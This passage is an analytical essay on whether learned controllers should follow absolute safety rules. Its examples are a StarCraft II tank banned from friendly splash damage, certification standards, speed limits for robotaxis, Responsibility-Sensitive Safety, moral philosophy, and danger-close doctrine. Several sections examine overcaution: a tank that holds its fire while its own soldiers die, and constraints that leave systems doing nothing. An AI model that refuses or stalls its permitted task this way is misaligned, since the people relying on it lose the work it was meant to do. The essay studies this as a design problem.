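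A ban could, however, make approval easier. If the tank would otherwise occasionally kill someone on its own side, the risk is high and needs the acquisition executive's acceptance. If the ban makes such deaths improbable, the risk falls to medium and the programme manager can accept it. Engineers may therefore prefer a strict rule even if a milder one would save more soldiers. But a proof about the controller alone would not let them classify the hazard as eliminated, because the sensors might still miss someone.

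Showing that a death is improbable could also take more testing than a limit of one in a million per battle would require, because the standard describes its probability levels over an item's whole life. If a tank fights 100 battles in its life, the chance of a friendly death must be below about one in 100 million per battle. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 300 million battles without a friendly death.

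### Approval of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons also fall under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its stated purposes include setting guidelines to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which is a weaker aim than preventing every failure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original 2012 directive defined an unintended engagement as the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The definition mentions "unacceptable levels" of collateral damage, which implies that some levels are acceptable.

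Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* explains that senior officials must review each autonomous weapon before development and deployment, unless it qualifies for an exemption. The law of war and the rules of engagement limit how commanders may use an approved weapon.

The directive is now under revision. As of March 2026, it had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On June 5, a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the yearly reviews are meant to keep pace with advances in AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written after the memorandum, describes the update as pending and calls for tighter definitions.

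### Software certification in civil aviation

Civil aviation comes closer to demanding strict compliance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (Sherifi, 2024) describes DO-178C as the widely accepted standard for aircraft software. Engineers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, allows a proof to count as evidence. Both documents date from 2011.

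Under these standards, software that does not meet a requirement is defective, no matter how well the aircraft flies. But the standards regulate how well the software matches its requirements, and largely leave the content of those requirements to the engineers who design the aircraft. A requirement can specify a task, such as "extend the landing gear when the pilot commands it", as well as a limit, such as "never exceed this bank angle". Engineers can also write exceptions into a requirement, as the StarCraft II researchers did for very effective shots.

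Some certification rules are absolute. For large aeroplanes, no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, even if engineers calculate that it is extremely unlikely. Manufacturers have to duplicate critical parts to comply, which makes aircraft heavier and more expensive. But the rule also protects against mistakes in the calculation, which is the best argument for an absolute rule when the probabilities are uncertain.

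Learned controllers are hard to certify under this system. Sherifi points out that engineers can't trace a neural network's individual weights to requirements and find it hard to show that the network has no unintended behaviour. He thinks such networks can be deployed if engineers write specific requirements, support them with evidence and provide backup procedures. A safety filter that switches to a conventional controller is one such backup.

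Regulators have been slow to write rules for reinforcement learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in early 2023, but Ribeiro and colleagues note that it covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples. They concluded that reinforcement learning had no legal framework for safe deployment in air transport. According to Sherifi, ARP6983, a dedicated standard for AI in aviation, was still in development in December 2024 and was aimed at systems that assist people.

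Ribeiro and colleagues propose their own rules, with four levels of scrutiny based on how much harm a system could do and how much authority it has. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Under these rules, the learner should never output a forbidden action, and no sequence of its actions should lead to an undesirable state. This is close to an absolute rule, but no regulator has adopted it in this form.

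### What counts as acceptably safe

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, propose a structure for arguing that a learning system is safe enough to use. Bragg worked for the missile manufacturer MBDA and Habli for the University of York. Their top-level claim is that the system is "acceptably safe", and the people affected have to help decide what is acceptable. To support it, engineers must show that:

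- the system's current configuration is safe;
- it can change its behaviour safely as it learns;
- if it can't, it can move safely to a fail-safe state;
- that state is itself safe, even if the system can then do less.

Bragg and Habli discuss how to choose rewards and costs, because a learner that is too cautious may bring little benefit and one that is too free may be dangerous. They also warn that excessive safety constraints might reduce overall safety, because forbidding an action may prevent the learner from discovering that it is the safest one available. A learner that never makes a mistake may also learn less about what is dangerous. They suggest letting it make mistakes in simulation, but note that a simulation may differ from the real environment.

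A fail-safe state can be dangerous if the system enters it at the wrong moment. In one of Bragg and Habli's examples, a car might keep control until it is slow enough for a human driver to take over safely. They argue these points but do not test them. The tank's staged defeat does illustrate the problem, because holding fire looks like the tank's natural fail-safe state.

### RL-STPA and the hazards of a learned controller

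RL-STPA, the method that Senczyszyn and colleagues tested on their drone, is a way to look for such hazards before deployment. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats accidents as failures to control a whole system rather than as chains of broken parts. Engineers proceed roughly as follows:

1. They list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the constraints that would prevent the hazards.
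2. They divide the mission into phases, such as navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing.
3. For each phase, they list the ways the controller could cause a hazard. It might fail to act, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time or act too weakly.
4. They add disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delays to a simulation, and record when the controller fails.
5. They restrict where the system may operate, or change its training and repeat the analysis.

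The drone had to deliver a package in a forest. The researchers counted a failed mission as a loss, along with injury and damage, and listed dodging an obstacle that wasn't there as an unsafe action. A drone that stayed on the ground would therefore count as hazardous. But both constraints they derived concern distance from obstacles, and neither requires the drone to arrive.

| Wind (metres per second) | Successful attempts to pass one tree |
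|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

From these results, Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, among obstacles of the size it trained on. The evidence for this is weak. At 95 per cent confidence, 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. At 4.5 metres per second, the drone failed once in 20 attempts, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22 per cent.

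Even in still air, the drone also came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres that the researchers had said it must keep. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides on the same project by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), states instead that the drone kept the minimum distance in the baseline test. The later paper treats the violation as a weakness to correct in training, and its remedy is a penalty for flying too close rather than an absolute rule.

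The slides present RL-STPA as part of a US Army-funded process for qualifying learned controllers. The researchers report that training with wind raised the success rate from 55 to 95 per cent. They acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every hazard, and they suggest combining it with formal verification.

### Requirements to act as well as to refrain

Engineers can guard against an overcautious system by adding functional requirements, which specify what the system must do, and availability requirements, which specify how often it must be able to do it. For the tank, the functional requirement might be "if an enemy is in range and no friend is within the blast, fire within three seconds". The availability requirement might be that the gun is ready in at least 99 per cent of such moments. A tank that never fires would then fail certification.

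Existing frameworks leave room for such requirements. The Department of Defense counts a function as safety-critical if its failure to operate would directly cause a severe accident. Whether this covers the tank's gun is debatable, because the department defines an accident as unintentional harm and the enemy kills soldiers on purpose. A more general framework from NASA and several aerospace companies, the Overarching Properties, would cover it more clearly. As Sherifi explains, engineers using this framework must show three things:

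- The behaviour they have defined is a correct and complete account of the behaviour people want.
- The system behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions.
- Any part of the system that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

A specification that only forbids friendly fire would fail the first test, because people also want the tank to fight.

These requirements can prevent avoidable losses in performance, such as those that occur when a tank keeps twice the necessary distance from its own soldiers. They can't prevent the losses caused by the ban itself. In a close fight, every enemy may have a friendly soldier next to him. The requirement to fire then never applies, so the tank can meet every requirement without firing.

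A stronger requirement, such as winning 90 per cent of close fights, might be impossible to meet under the ban, but engineers would discover the conflict before the tank entered service. Someone would then have to resolve it. An official could relax the ban and accept the risk to friendly soldiers, or the army could give the tank a second weapon without a blast. The authority could also certify the tank only for open ground, where the ban may not reduce its performance. That would keep the ban, but soldiers in a close fight would have to fight without the tank.

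## The comparison with speed limits

*Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* briefly compares the tank's ban with a speed limit. It gives the example of an ideal driving controller that scores well for short journeys and low fuel use. Without a constraint, such a controller "would likely optimize to illegal behaviors in some cases". A speed limit slows the controller by design, and few people would consider that a flaw in the limit.

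The words "in some cases" matter because fuel use rises with speed. Suppose overcoming air resistance takes 3 litres of fuel per 100 km at 100 km/h, and this amount grows with the square of the speed. Fuel costs €1.80 a litre, and the car's owner values an hour at €20. If *u* is the speed in hundreds of km/h, the part of the cost of a 100 km trip that depends on speed is

20/*u* + 5.4*u*².

The trip costs least at about 123 km/h, at €24.43. At 100 km/h it costs €25.40, so a 100 km/h limit adds about €0.97 per trip. For an owner who values an hour at €10, the cheapest speed is about 97 km/h, which is below the limit, so the limit adds no cost.

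### Minutes lost and metres gained

Apart from its effect on fuel use, a lower speed limit makes trips longer and stopping distances shorter. The table is based on a one-second reaction time followed by braking at 7 m/s².

| | 130 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 100 km | 46.2 min | 60.0 min |
| Distance travelled before braking | 36 m | 28 m |
| Braking distance | 93 m | 55 m |
| Total stopping distance | 129 m | 83 m |

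The slower car arrives 13.8 minutes later but needs 46 fewer metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 83 metres ahead, the slower car stops just short of it, while the faster one hits it at about 92 km/h. The faster car has only 47 metres left after the reaction distance, and braking over those metres removes only half of its kinetic energy.

These assumptions suit an automated car that reacts quickly on a dry road. Groza (2017), in *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour*, uses a friction value common in accident reconstruction, which gives a deceleration of almost 7 m/s². He puts a typical human reaction time at 1.5 seconds, which would add 18 metres at 130 km/h and 14 metres at 100 km/h.

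Groza also cites earlier research on countries that lowered their speed limits. Sweden cut a limit from 110 to 90 km/h and had 21 per cent fewer fatal crashes. Germany cut one from 60 to 50 km/h, and crashes of all kinds fell by 20 per cent. Comparisons like these can also reflect other changes, such as safer cars.

A common rule of thumb in road-safety research is that fatal crashes vary with roughly the fourth power of average speed. If Swedish drivers had slowed down in proportion to the limit, the rule would predict about 55 per cent fewer fatal crashes. A fall of 21 per cent corresponds to a drop in average speed of only about 6 per cent. This is plausible, because drivers usually reduce their speed by less than the reduction in the limit. Cars that obeyed the limit exactly might therefore have a larger fall in fatal crashes. If average speed fell from 130 to 100 km/h, the rule would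 predict 65 per cent fewer, although the rule is based on human traffic.

In the United States, speeding contributed to 11,258 deaths in 2020, nearly a third of all traffic deaths, according to government figures in Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has an interest in the subject because it advertises that its cars keep to the limit. The government's count also includes deaths in crashes where drivers went too fast for the conditions without exceeding the limit. Some of the crashes counted would have been fatal at a lower speed too.

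Fewer deaths do not automatically outweigh the lost time. Suppose that at 130 km/h two people die for every billion kilometres driven, and that each car carries one person. Slowing to 100 km/h would prevent 1.3 of those deaths and add about 2.3 million hours of driving. That is roughly 200 years of travel time for each death prevented, which is longer than anyone lives. Counting serious injuries, fuel and noise would strengthen the case for the limit, but the lost time still matters even though each driver loses only minutes.

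### How a speed limit differs from a ban on friendly fire

Both rules lower a score on purpose. The table sets out the other parts of the comparison.

| | Speed limit | Ban on friendly splash damage |
|---|---|---|
| Task objective | Short travel time, low fuel use | Living soldiers, a weakened enemy, a quick finish |
| Rule | Stay at or below the posted speed | Never fire a shell that would harm a friend |
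| Who bears the loss | People in the car, and sometimes those behind it | The tank's own side |
| Who is protected | Everyone on the road | Soldiers on the tank's own side |
| Who enforces it | Police, courts and vehicle regulators | Engineers and certification authorities, before use |

Speeding saves time for the people in the car, while pedestrians and other drivers bear much of the danger. A speed limit stops drivers from putting others at risk to save time. In the staged battle, the ban protects the marines, but they are also the ones who die when the tank holds its fire. A marine could therefore object to the ban for his own safety, while a pedestrian has little reason to object to a speed limit on those grounds.

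The losses are also spread differently. A speed limit adds a few minutes to almost every fast trip. The ban makes no difference in most battles but might cause the army to lose a few outright. If the army lost 50 more soldiers because of the ban in one battle out of a hundred, the average loss would be half a soldier per battle, the same as losing one soldier in every second battle. An army can plan for the steady loss and send replacements, but losing 50 soldiers at once may also mean losing the position they held.

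A loss concentrated in a few cases is also harder to measure. Engineers can estimate how much time a speed limit adds from a handful of trips. But if the ban matters in one battle out of a hundred, there is a 37 per cent chance that it will not matter in any of a hundred test battles, and the engineers might conclude that it does not reduce performance.

A speed limit restricts a cause of harm, while the ban prohibits the harm itself. The equivalent of the ban for a car would be "never hit a person", and the equivalent of a speed limit for the tank would be "never fire within 30 metres of a friend". Most speeding hurts nobody, and a car below the limit can still kill. But if the tank's prediction is right, every violation of the ban wounds a friendly soldier, so a strict ban is easier to defend than a strict speed limit.

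The speed limit is easier to check because it requires only the car's speed and the posted limit, whereas the tank has to predict what a shell will do to everyone near the target. Even so, a car can get the posted limit wrong. A related headline in Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) refers to a Belgian safety group's finding that Tesla's supervised driving system often misreads limits.

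Many countries exempt ambulances, fire engines and police cars from speed limits in an emergency, because a few minutes can decide whether someone lives. The exemption covers only certain vehicles and tasks, and a siren makes it visible to everyone nearby. Other drivers don't qualify just because they think their trip is important. The StarCraft II ban has no such exemption, although armed forces make exceptions to their own rules.

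### Obeying a limit that other drivers ignore

The performance lost to a speed limit also depends on other drivers. Axios' *Waymo's monitoring your driving speed in San Francisco* (2023) reports that Waymo watched traffic in San Francisco and Phoenix for ten days and found drivers speeding up to 47 per cent of the time. The 47 per cent figure comes from Phoenix roads with a 35 mph limit.

*Waymo's Highway Launch*, an article in the Road to Autonomy newsletter, calls a car at 65 mph in traffic moving at 75 to 80 mph "a rolling obstacle". Other drivers have to brake or change lanes to get past it, and the article asks whether robotaxis should match the speed of traffic instead. It cites data from David Solomon, an American researcher who found in the 1960s that cars much slower or much faster than average crashed more often. Later researchers questioned the result for slow cars, partly because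 the data included cars that were slowing down to turn.

The planning scholar Marcel Moran takes the opposite view in *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025). He argues that people are far more likely to survive a collision with a car that keeps to the limit, and that such cars make him less anxious on the pavement or in a bike lane. His case is strongest for city streets, where cars mix with pedestrians, while the newsletter's argument is about motorways.

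On a motorway, a driver at 78 mph gains on a car at 65 mph by about 6 metres per second, and from 100 metres behind has about 17 seconds to notice it. The danger of a collision is greater in dense traffic, where drivers see the slower car late. It would shrink as more cars obeyed the limit, because speeds would then differ less.

### Speed limits in automated cars since 2025

Governments can enforce a speed limit by punishing drivers or by restricting what vehicles can do. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) calls the second approach "compliance through architecture". In 1977, for instance, the United Kingdom added a maximum design speed of 30 mph to its legal definition of a moped. McLachlan and colleagues consider speed limits a simple case for self-driving cars, whose software must be able to keep them within the posted limit.

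Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has needed intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and either warns the driver or resists further acceleration. The driver can override it with the accelerator or switch it off, so it is closer to a reminder than to an absolute rule.

Even Waymo, the most law-abiding large operator, allows exceptions to the speed limit. Its policy is to follow the posted limit, but its cars may go slightly faster, for example to change lanes, according to Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway* reports that the company kept an exception for safety "in extraordinary circumstances" when it opened motorway trips to the public in November 2025. Roads & Bridges' *Waymo Expands Self-Driving Robotaxi Service to Highways in Three U.S. Cities* puts the excess at a few miles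 per hour for a short time.

Tesla gives drivers more freedom. Its supervised system, long sold as Full Self-Driving, steers the car while a human watches. In the United States it offers driving modes from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Tesla advertises "Mad Max" as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the next fastest mode, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla about the mode. The agency said that the human at the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic law, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

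That answer doesn't work for a robotaxi with no driver. In October 2026, NHTSA began to evaluate a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones. The agency estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) describes the evidence as three social media videos and four incidents in the agency's database, with no reported crashes or injuries. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027, to decide whether to open a formal investigation.

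NHTSA does not approve driving systems before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency investigates afterwards, according to *Tesla under review after robotaxi seen in wrong lane* (Profit by Pakistan Today, 2025). California police could once give traffic tickets only to human drivers, but since July 1, 2026, they have been able to send the manufacturer of a driverless car a notice of noncompliance. The state's motor vehicle department then reviews the incident, according to *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

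Tesla's supervised self-driving system needed approval in Europe before it could be sold, so authorities there argued about speeding before most drivers could buy it. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved the system in April 2026 and backed its use across the EU. The system let drivers set a "speed offset" above the legal limit, and Sweden's transport administration recommended voting against EU approval unless Tesla removed this option. TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla's supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026) quotes the administration's warning that systematic speeding by automated systems "risks undermining the legal framework". Estonia and Denmark had already allowed the system, and their officials pointed out that the driver remains responsible.

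Tesla later asked for changes, and the RDW approved them in November. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that the system may now exceed speed limits in Europe by at most 10 per cent, down from 50 per cent. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, this lowers the maximum from 75 km/h to 55. A car has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy at 75 km/h as at 50, and 1.21 times as much at 55.

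Member states may vote on the system on December 15, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population.

A 10 per cent margin could become the new limit. A controller that minimises travel time will drive at 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone wherever traffic permits. If regulators want cars to use the margin only in unusual situations, they have to specify those situations as well as the size of the margin.

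### When a car might have to break a rule

Suppose an automated car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line, which it is not allowed to cross. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) collected experts' views on such a case. Several thought the car should overtake, because staying behind could confuse or frustrate other people and even create danger. The experts generally agreed that strict obedience should not override safety and the flow of traffic. These are judgements rather than crash data, but they show why an absolute rule against crossing the line would be hard to accept.

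Human drivers can appeal to necessity, a legal defence for someone who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes attempts to give cars something similar. In one, engineers write each traffic rule as a base rule with layers of exceptions, so that software can tell a justified violation from an unjustified one. Rulebooks do much the same by ranking some rules above others.

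The main objection is that an automated car has no driver who is liable for deciding to break a rule, as *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a study of how to put British road rules into software, points out. A human driver who crosses the line decides to do so and can be held responsible in court. A manufacturer's misjudgment about an exception also has wider effects than a driver's, because every car with the same software will repeat it. And "obey the limit unless breaking it is necessary" is too vague for an auditor to check.

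Lawmakers can meet much of this objection by writing the exception into the law. The British Highway Code allows drivers to cross a solid white centre line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road ahead is clear. An automated car can measure both conditions, so it can overtake without breaking the law.

The argument for flexibility is weaker for speed limits than for lane markings. A solid line could trap a car behind a broken-down lorry for hours, while a speed limit only makes the trip longer. The difficult cases last a few seconds, such as when a car is overtaking and another appears ahead. Speeding up briefly may then be safest, and a narrow exception like Waymo's would allow it. But a careful controller would seldom start to overtake unless it could finish within the limit.

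### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Safety rules for cars can also cause excessive caution. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a well-known proposal from researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, tries to prevent this. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced RSS, first rejects the rule that a car must never be in an accident. A car could be sure of following that rule only by staying parked, because on a motorway with more than two lanes it can have others on every side, and nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it.

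RSS requires instead that the car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It is based on the legal duty of care, and turns five pieces of common sense into mathematics:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not take the right of way if others have not given it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

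Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the rules to match how people interpret the law, to permit a proof of compliance, and to be useful, meaning that the car should drive with some agility and not hold up traffic. Their example of a rule that isn't useful is one that forbids a car to affect anyone else's driving. A car that followed it could change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody behind would have to slow down. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) sums up the intention as forbidding aggressive driving while permitting assertive driving.

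The rule against hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap. Let *v*ᵣ be the speed of the rear car and *v*_f that of the car in front. The rear car takes a time *ρ* to respond, during which it might still accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The gap must be at least

*v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*B*),

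or zero if this is negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

How cautious the rule is depends heavily on *B*. In the table, both cars travel at 100 km/h, and the rear car responds within one second, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 6 m/s². The last column shows how many cars, each 5 metres long, could pass per hour in one lane if they all kept the minimum gap.

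| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 38 m | 2,300 |
| 8 m/s² | 54 m | 1,700 |
| 10 m/s² | 64 m | 1,400 |
| No upper bound | 103 m | 900 |

With no upper bound on braking, the rear car has to treat every car in front as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic. With a bound of 8 m/s², the lane carries almost twice as many cars, but if the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the proof no longer holds and the cars may collide. Setting *B* therefore means deciding how much safety to give up for more traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set it, because it determines what every driver may assume about the others.

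Once regulators have fixed the numbers, the rule is absolute, and engineers can prove that a car obeys it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) did this for cars that follow one another, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and proved that the model rules out collisions under its assumptions. Other parts of RSS may need more work. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) translated some RSS rules into a logic of obligations and found that they had undesirable consequences.

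RSS also avoids some of the delay that a speed limit causes. It does not slow a car on an empty road, because the required gap matters only when another car is nearby. At 130 km/h, with a bound of 8 m/s², the gap grows from 54 to 77 metres, so a car can drive fast if it has the room. A speed limit applies whether or not anyone is near, so it adds more travel time but also protects people the car's sensors have missed.

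## When obeying the rule may cost the whole force

In the hardest case for a ban on friendly fire, every action the ban permits will probably lose the force, and one forbidden shot would probably save most of it. Situation B in the earlier example of six soldiers comes close, because a shot that is certain to kill one of them saves 4.2 lives on average. A designer who foresees such a case has to decide whether to write an exception and, if so, who or what may invoke it.

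### The case for an exception

The simplest argument is that fewer people die. It will not persuade anyone who doubts that the number of deaths should decide the question, because the same reasoning would let the tank shell a medic who was otherwise in no danger if that saved two riflemen.

A better argument is that all six soldiers have good reason to agree to the exception before the battle, when none of them knows who will be standing next to the target. If each is equally likely to be that person, the exception raises everyone's chance of surviving situation B from 5 per cent to 75 per cent, since 4.5 of the six survive on average when the tank fires. Even the soldier whom the shell kills loses very little, because he had only a 5 per cent chance of living otherwise. In situation A he would have had a 40 per cent chance, so he could object more strongly, and the medic who was in no danger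 would lose nearly everything.

The reply is that nobody has asked the soldiers whether they accept the exception, and that positions in battle are not assigned at random. Troops who lead an assault are close to the enemy more often than others, so an exception shifts risk towards them. An army could at least explain the exception before deployment, although soldiers who must follow orders are not entirely free to refuse it.

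Some soldiers have explicitly consented to being fired on by their own side. In December 1944, John Fox, an American artillery observer in the Italian village of Sommocolonia, called for shells on his own position as German troops closed in. He died there, and the United States awarded him the Medal of Honor in 1997. Fox's request gave his side much stronger grounds for firing than a machine has when it only infers what a soldier would have wanted.

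Commanders have also accepted friendly-fire deaths as part of a plan. In the First World War, infantry advanced behind a "creeping barrage", a line of shellfire from their own guns that moved forward ahead of them. Officers told them to follow it closely even though some shells would fall short, because a wider gap gave the enemy time to get back to their machine guns. Supporters of the absolute rule can reply that these officers accepted a risk, whereas the tank's software predicts that a particular shell will hit a particular man. It is unclear how much this difference matters, because an officer who orders thousands of shells fired just ahead of his own men can be nearly certain that the shells will kill some of them.

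### Killing and failing to save

The enemy will kill the soldiers if the tank holds its fire, but if it fires, their own side will kill one of them. Many philosophers think it matters who does the killing, even when firing leaves more people alive. Philippa Foot gave the argument its modern form in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In one of her examples, a hospital could save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. Foot thought the hospital must not make the gas, because the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them.

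Warren Quinn offered a reason for this in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989). He argued that a person's life and body are his own. If morality let others kill him whenever the total benefit was large enough, it would treat him as a resource that belongs to everyone. On this view, the ban gives each soldier a kind of veto over being killed for the sake of the rest.

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels attacked the distinction between killing and letting die. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns the child in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, finds the child already drowning and watches. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, since the two men seem equally bad. Shelly Kagan also rejects the distinction, but in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) he objected to this kind of argument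 because a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and still make a difference in another.

The distinction is harder to apply to the tank than to the hospital. Foot's patient would have lived if the hospital had done nothing, while the soldier beside the target would probably have died. The army also sent the soldiers into the battle and put the tank there to protect them, so it owes them more than a bystander would. And a designer who writes the ban acts before the battle, when no one is yet in danger, and chooses between two policies that will each lead to some deaths. Someone who accepts Foot's principle could therefore still allow the shot in situation B, and forbid it when the person in the blast is the medic.

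Few defenders of the distinction think it outweighs every possible loss. Under "threshold deontology", killing an innocent person is wrong even to save several others, but becomes permissible when enough lives are at stake. Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. Michael Walzer sets a very high one in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allowing leaders to override the rights of innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", when a whole political community faces imminent disaster. Losing a battle is not enough. Walzer had enemy civilians in mind rather than a country's own soldiers, who have at least accepted some danger, but his test suggests that losing "the whole force" has no special moral status by itself. If the whole force is six soldiers, losing it is worse than six separate deaths only if other people depended on them, for example to hold a bridge.

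An absolute rule may also help soldiers trust the tank. If they know it may decide to shell them, they have reason to keep their distance, and a tank cannot support infantry who avoid it. The best reply is that they may equally distrust a tank that would let the enemy overrun them. An army could ask its own troops which fear is stronger, and the answer may differ between volunteers who trained with the tank and allies who are new to it.

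The remaining argument for the absolute rule is that people and machines misjudge emergencies. This argument does not depend on any view about killing, and there is more evidence on it.

### Danger-close fire

Armed forces regularly fire near their own troops. U.S. Air Force doctrine classifies air strikes close to friendly ground troops as close air support, a distinct kind of operation in which pilots and ground units must coordinate in detail. The doctrine sets no fixed distance for "close", and its stated aim is to hit the right targets and reduce friendly fire.

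An attack counts as "danger close" when the risk to friendly troops passes a set level. *Strafe angle and riccochet in danger close tasking*, a discussion on a flight-simulator forum, quotes the rule from the 2014 edition of the US joint manual on close air support. The threshold is the distance at which a friendly soldier has a 0.1 per cent chance of incapacitation, meaning a wound that stops him from fighting. Inside that distance, the ground commander must accept responsibility for the risk by passing his initials to the aircraft through the controller who directs the strike. The forum is a second-hand source, and the definition changes from time to time, as the list of revisions in *JP 3-09.3*, the manual itself, shows. For artillery, American observers have traditionally announced "danger close" when shells will land within 600 metres of friendly troops.

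If 30 soldiers are exactly at the 0.1 per cent distance, each attack disables 0.03 of them on average, or one soldier in about 33 attacks. US doctrine does not forbid this, and the rule as quoted sets no upper limit on the risk that the commander may accept at closer range. The commander of the endangered soldiers makes the decision, rather than the pilot. His decision is not the same as their consent, but he knows them and may be standing among them.

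The procedure takes time and restricts the attack. Pilots should fly parallel to the friendly line so that bombs landing long or short miss it, but this may not be the safest or quickest approach. Major Brady (2020) argues that air forces apply such tight control to many more missions than need it. He expects this to cause serious problems in a war against an equally strong enemy.

### Fire lines and weapons-control orders

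A restrictive fire line lies between two friendly forces that are moving towards each other. Neither may fire across it, or let the effects of its weapons cross it, without first coordinating with the other. *JP 3-09*, the US manual on joint fire support, lists the term alongside the restrictive fire area, which applies similar limits to a marked zone. The line protects soldiers whom the shooter cannot see. But it also gives nearby enemy troops some shelter until the two headquarters have agreed on a shot, and it can block a safe shot if it has not been updated since the forces moved.

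Air-defence crews work under one of three standing orders, which tell them how certain they must be before they shoot.

| Order | What crews may shoot at | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything they have not positively identified as friendly | They may shoot friends whose identification fails |
| Weapons tight | Only what they have positively identified as hostile | They may identify an enemy too late |
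| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a specific order | Enemies can attack others unopposed |

Even the strictest order allows firing in self-defence, so it is not an absolute rule. Weapons tight also does not help when a crew is certain that a target is hostile but is mistaken.

No armed force is known to ban every risk of friendly fire. A force that did would have to give up artillery support for its infantry, and probably most live-fire training. The StarCraft II ban is stricter than US practice in one respect, because it forbids shots that a US commander could accept despite the risk to their own soldiers.

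### Aircraft shot down by their own side

The official inquiries into friendly fire mostly concern mistakes. The crews thought they were shooting at the enemy, often in what looked like an emergency. They were not knowingly sacrificing a few comrades to save the rest.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory body to the US Secretary of Defense, they had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) explains that the system classified the Tornado as one of these missiles. A false alarm therefore triggered the self-defence exception. The system misclassified the F/A-18 as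 a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that the aircrew believed was an enemy missile site.

The board found three main weaknesses. The electronic system that tells friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot was largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software. Hawley, who studied the shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory, traces this trust back over years of development. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and operators' training did not include the warnings.

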